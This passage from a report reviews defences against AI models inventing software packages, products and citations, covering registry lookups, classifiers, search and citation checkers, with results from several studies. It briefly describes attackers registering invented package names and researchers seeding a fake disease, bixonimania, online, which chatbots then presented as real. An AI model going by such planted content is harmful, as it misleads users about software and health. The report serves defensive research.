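The researchers then put invented names in the prompts and told the models to install and use them. Without a defence, Mistral 7B's rates rose from 8–25% to 47–77%. Either retrieval or self-checking gave the lowest rate in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and language. Retrieval lowered Gemma 4B's Python rate from 77.2% to 11.4%, but raised Llama 8B's Rust rate from 49.1% to 71.4%. In Ruby, no defence brought any model below 55%. The methods that only adjust token choice were unreliable, probably because they don't involve checking a registry and the prompt makes the false name more likely.

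### When the name exists but the package is wrong

Raj and Sahu's warning tool for locally run models looks up each package name on PyPI, then uses a classifier to judge whether an existing package looks suspicious. In 385 runs with two Llama models, the tool flagged 179 of 823 names, 90 of which existed on PyPI. Raj and Sahu describe these 90 packages as lookalikes or low-quality projects, and conclude that a simple existence check would miss half of the models' bad recommendations.

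One of the names was `camelot`, which is the name programs use to import a well-known tool for extracting tables from PDF files. On PyPI that tool is called `camelot-py`, and `camelot` is a different package, so `pip install camelot` succeeds but installs the wrong project. That project may be legitimate, but it won't extract the tables.

The estimate of one half is probably too high, because the tool also collects names from import statements. The most frequently flagged name was `pil`, with 36 of the 90 flags, but correct code imports Pillow as `PIL`. The tool's table of import names doesn't prevent these flags, because the tool consults it only when PyPI has no package of that name. Five other flagged names, including `camelot`, are also the import names of well-known packages. The six names account for 54 of the 90 flags, some or all of which may have come from correct code. Raj and Sahu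 did not check each package by hand.

The classifier relies mainly on whether PyPI lists a maintainer and whether the project links to GitHub. A simple rule using those two facts did as well as the full classifier. But PyPI's public data often omits maintainers, and new packages may not have a GitHub link yet, so the tool can flag legitimate projects. An attacker could also add a convincing GitHub link, a case Raj and Sahu did not test.

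After flagging a name, the tool still needs an alternative to recommend. On 300 prompts, about a third of them designed to make the model invent something, the tool prompted Llama 3.1 8B to try again 114 times. Of those retries, 28 produced an answer with no flagged names. A larger Llama model then fixed 14 of the 85 remaining cases it tried. The two models often invented the same names, so Raj and Sahu recommend using a second model from a different family, though they have not tested this.

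A malicious package also passes an existence check once someone has registered it. A lookup in OSV, the database that Churilov used, can catch known malware but not a package that nobody has reported yet.

A company can go further by giving PackMonitor a list of packages that its staff have reviewed and approved. The model can then install only those packages, but staff have to keep the list current, and the list will exclude some useful packages. The model can still pair an approved name with a version that was never released, so the version needs its own check.

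### Searching for products and papers

For a product, an event or a medical condition, the usual check is a web search. Jung and Gonen noticed that search often helps commercial chatbots abstain when asked about invented things, probably because it finds no matches. They did not measure how often this happens. They also list cases where search may not help. A search for a rare term may return a few pages that the model misreads. In languages other than English, a search may find too little about something real, so the model wrongly questions whether it exists. Hospitals and security agencies may not allow their models to search the web.

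In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of search on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some unanswerable questions, such as how many eggs tigers lay, had false premises, but the set was not designed to test invented names. With search, the average accuracy of nine models on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but their average abstention rate on unanswerable questions fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Most of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3 3B. Without it, the average fell by only about 2.5 percentage points.

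The content of the search results made a much larger difference. Six models abstained 89% to 99% of the time when all the relevant evidence indicated that a question had no answer, but only 16% to 20% of the time when it all appeared to support an answer. Just 13% to 22% of the retrieved documents indicated that a question had no answer, since people mostly write about what is known. A search for an invented product feature is likewise likely to return pages about real features, and the model has to notice that none of them mentions the invented one.

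Telling the models that they could abstain, showing them examples, or having them first judge whether a question was answerable raised abstention by about 10 to 13 points and lowered accuracy by less than two points. Adding artificial documents stating that the questions had no answer raised abstention by only 3.6 points. Xie and colleagues suggest that these documents ranked too low in the results or that misleading pages outnumbered them.

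Automated citation checkers often reject real papers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* tested five of them on 104 references, 33 of which had problems such as wrong authors, faulty identifiers or no traceable source. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good references. HalluCiteChecker flagged 20 good references and missed 15 bad ones. If one reference in 100 were bad and the error rates stayed the same, RefChecker would flag about 50 good references for every bad one it caught. The checkers sometimes misread PDFs, and their databases are incomplete. Zhao and colleagues point out that references to non-English journals are especially likely to cause false alarms, so authors who cite these journals may have to defend more of their references.

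A checker can also make the opposite error, accepting an invented name because other people have repeated it. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, by aarontay, describes a nonexistent paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar. The paper may not have come from a language model, but a checker who treats citations as evidence that a paper exists, as Zhao and colleagues did in their audit, could accept it.

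A few online documents can make an invented name look real. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that researchers made up an eye condition called bixonimania and introduced it in 2024 through two blog posts and two preprints. Several popular chatbots later presented it as a possible explanation for sore, itchy eyes, according to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. A search that found the preprints would have seemed to confirm the diagnosis. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers also cited the preprints as genuine in the medical journal *Cureus*, which later retracted their paper.
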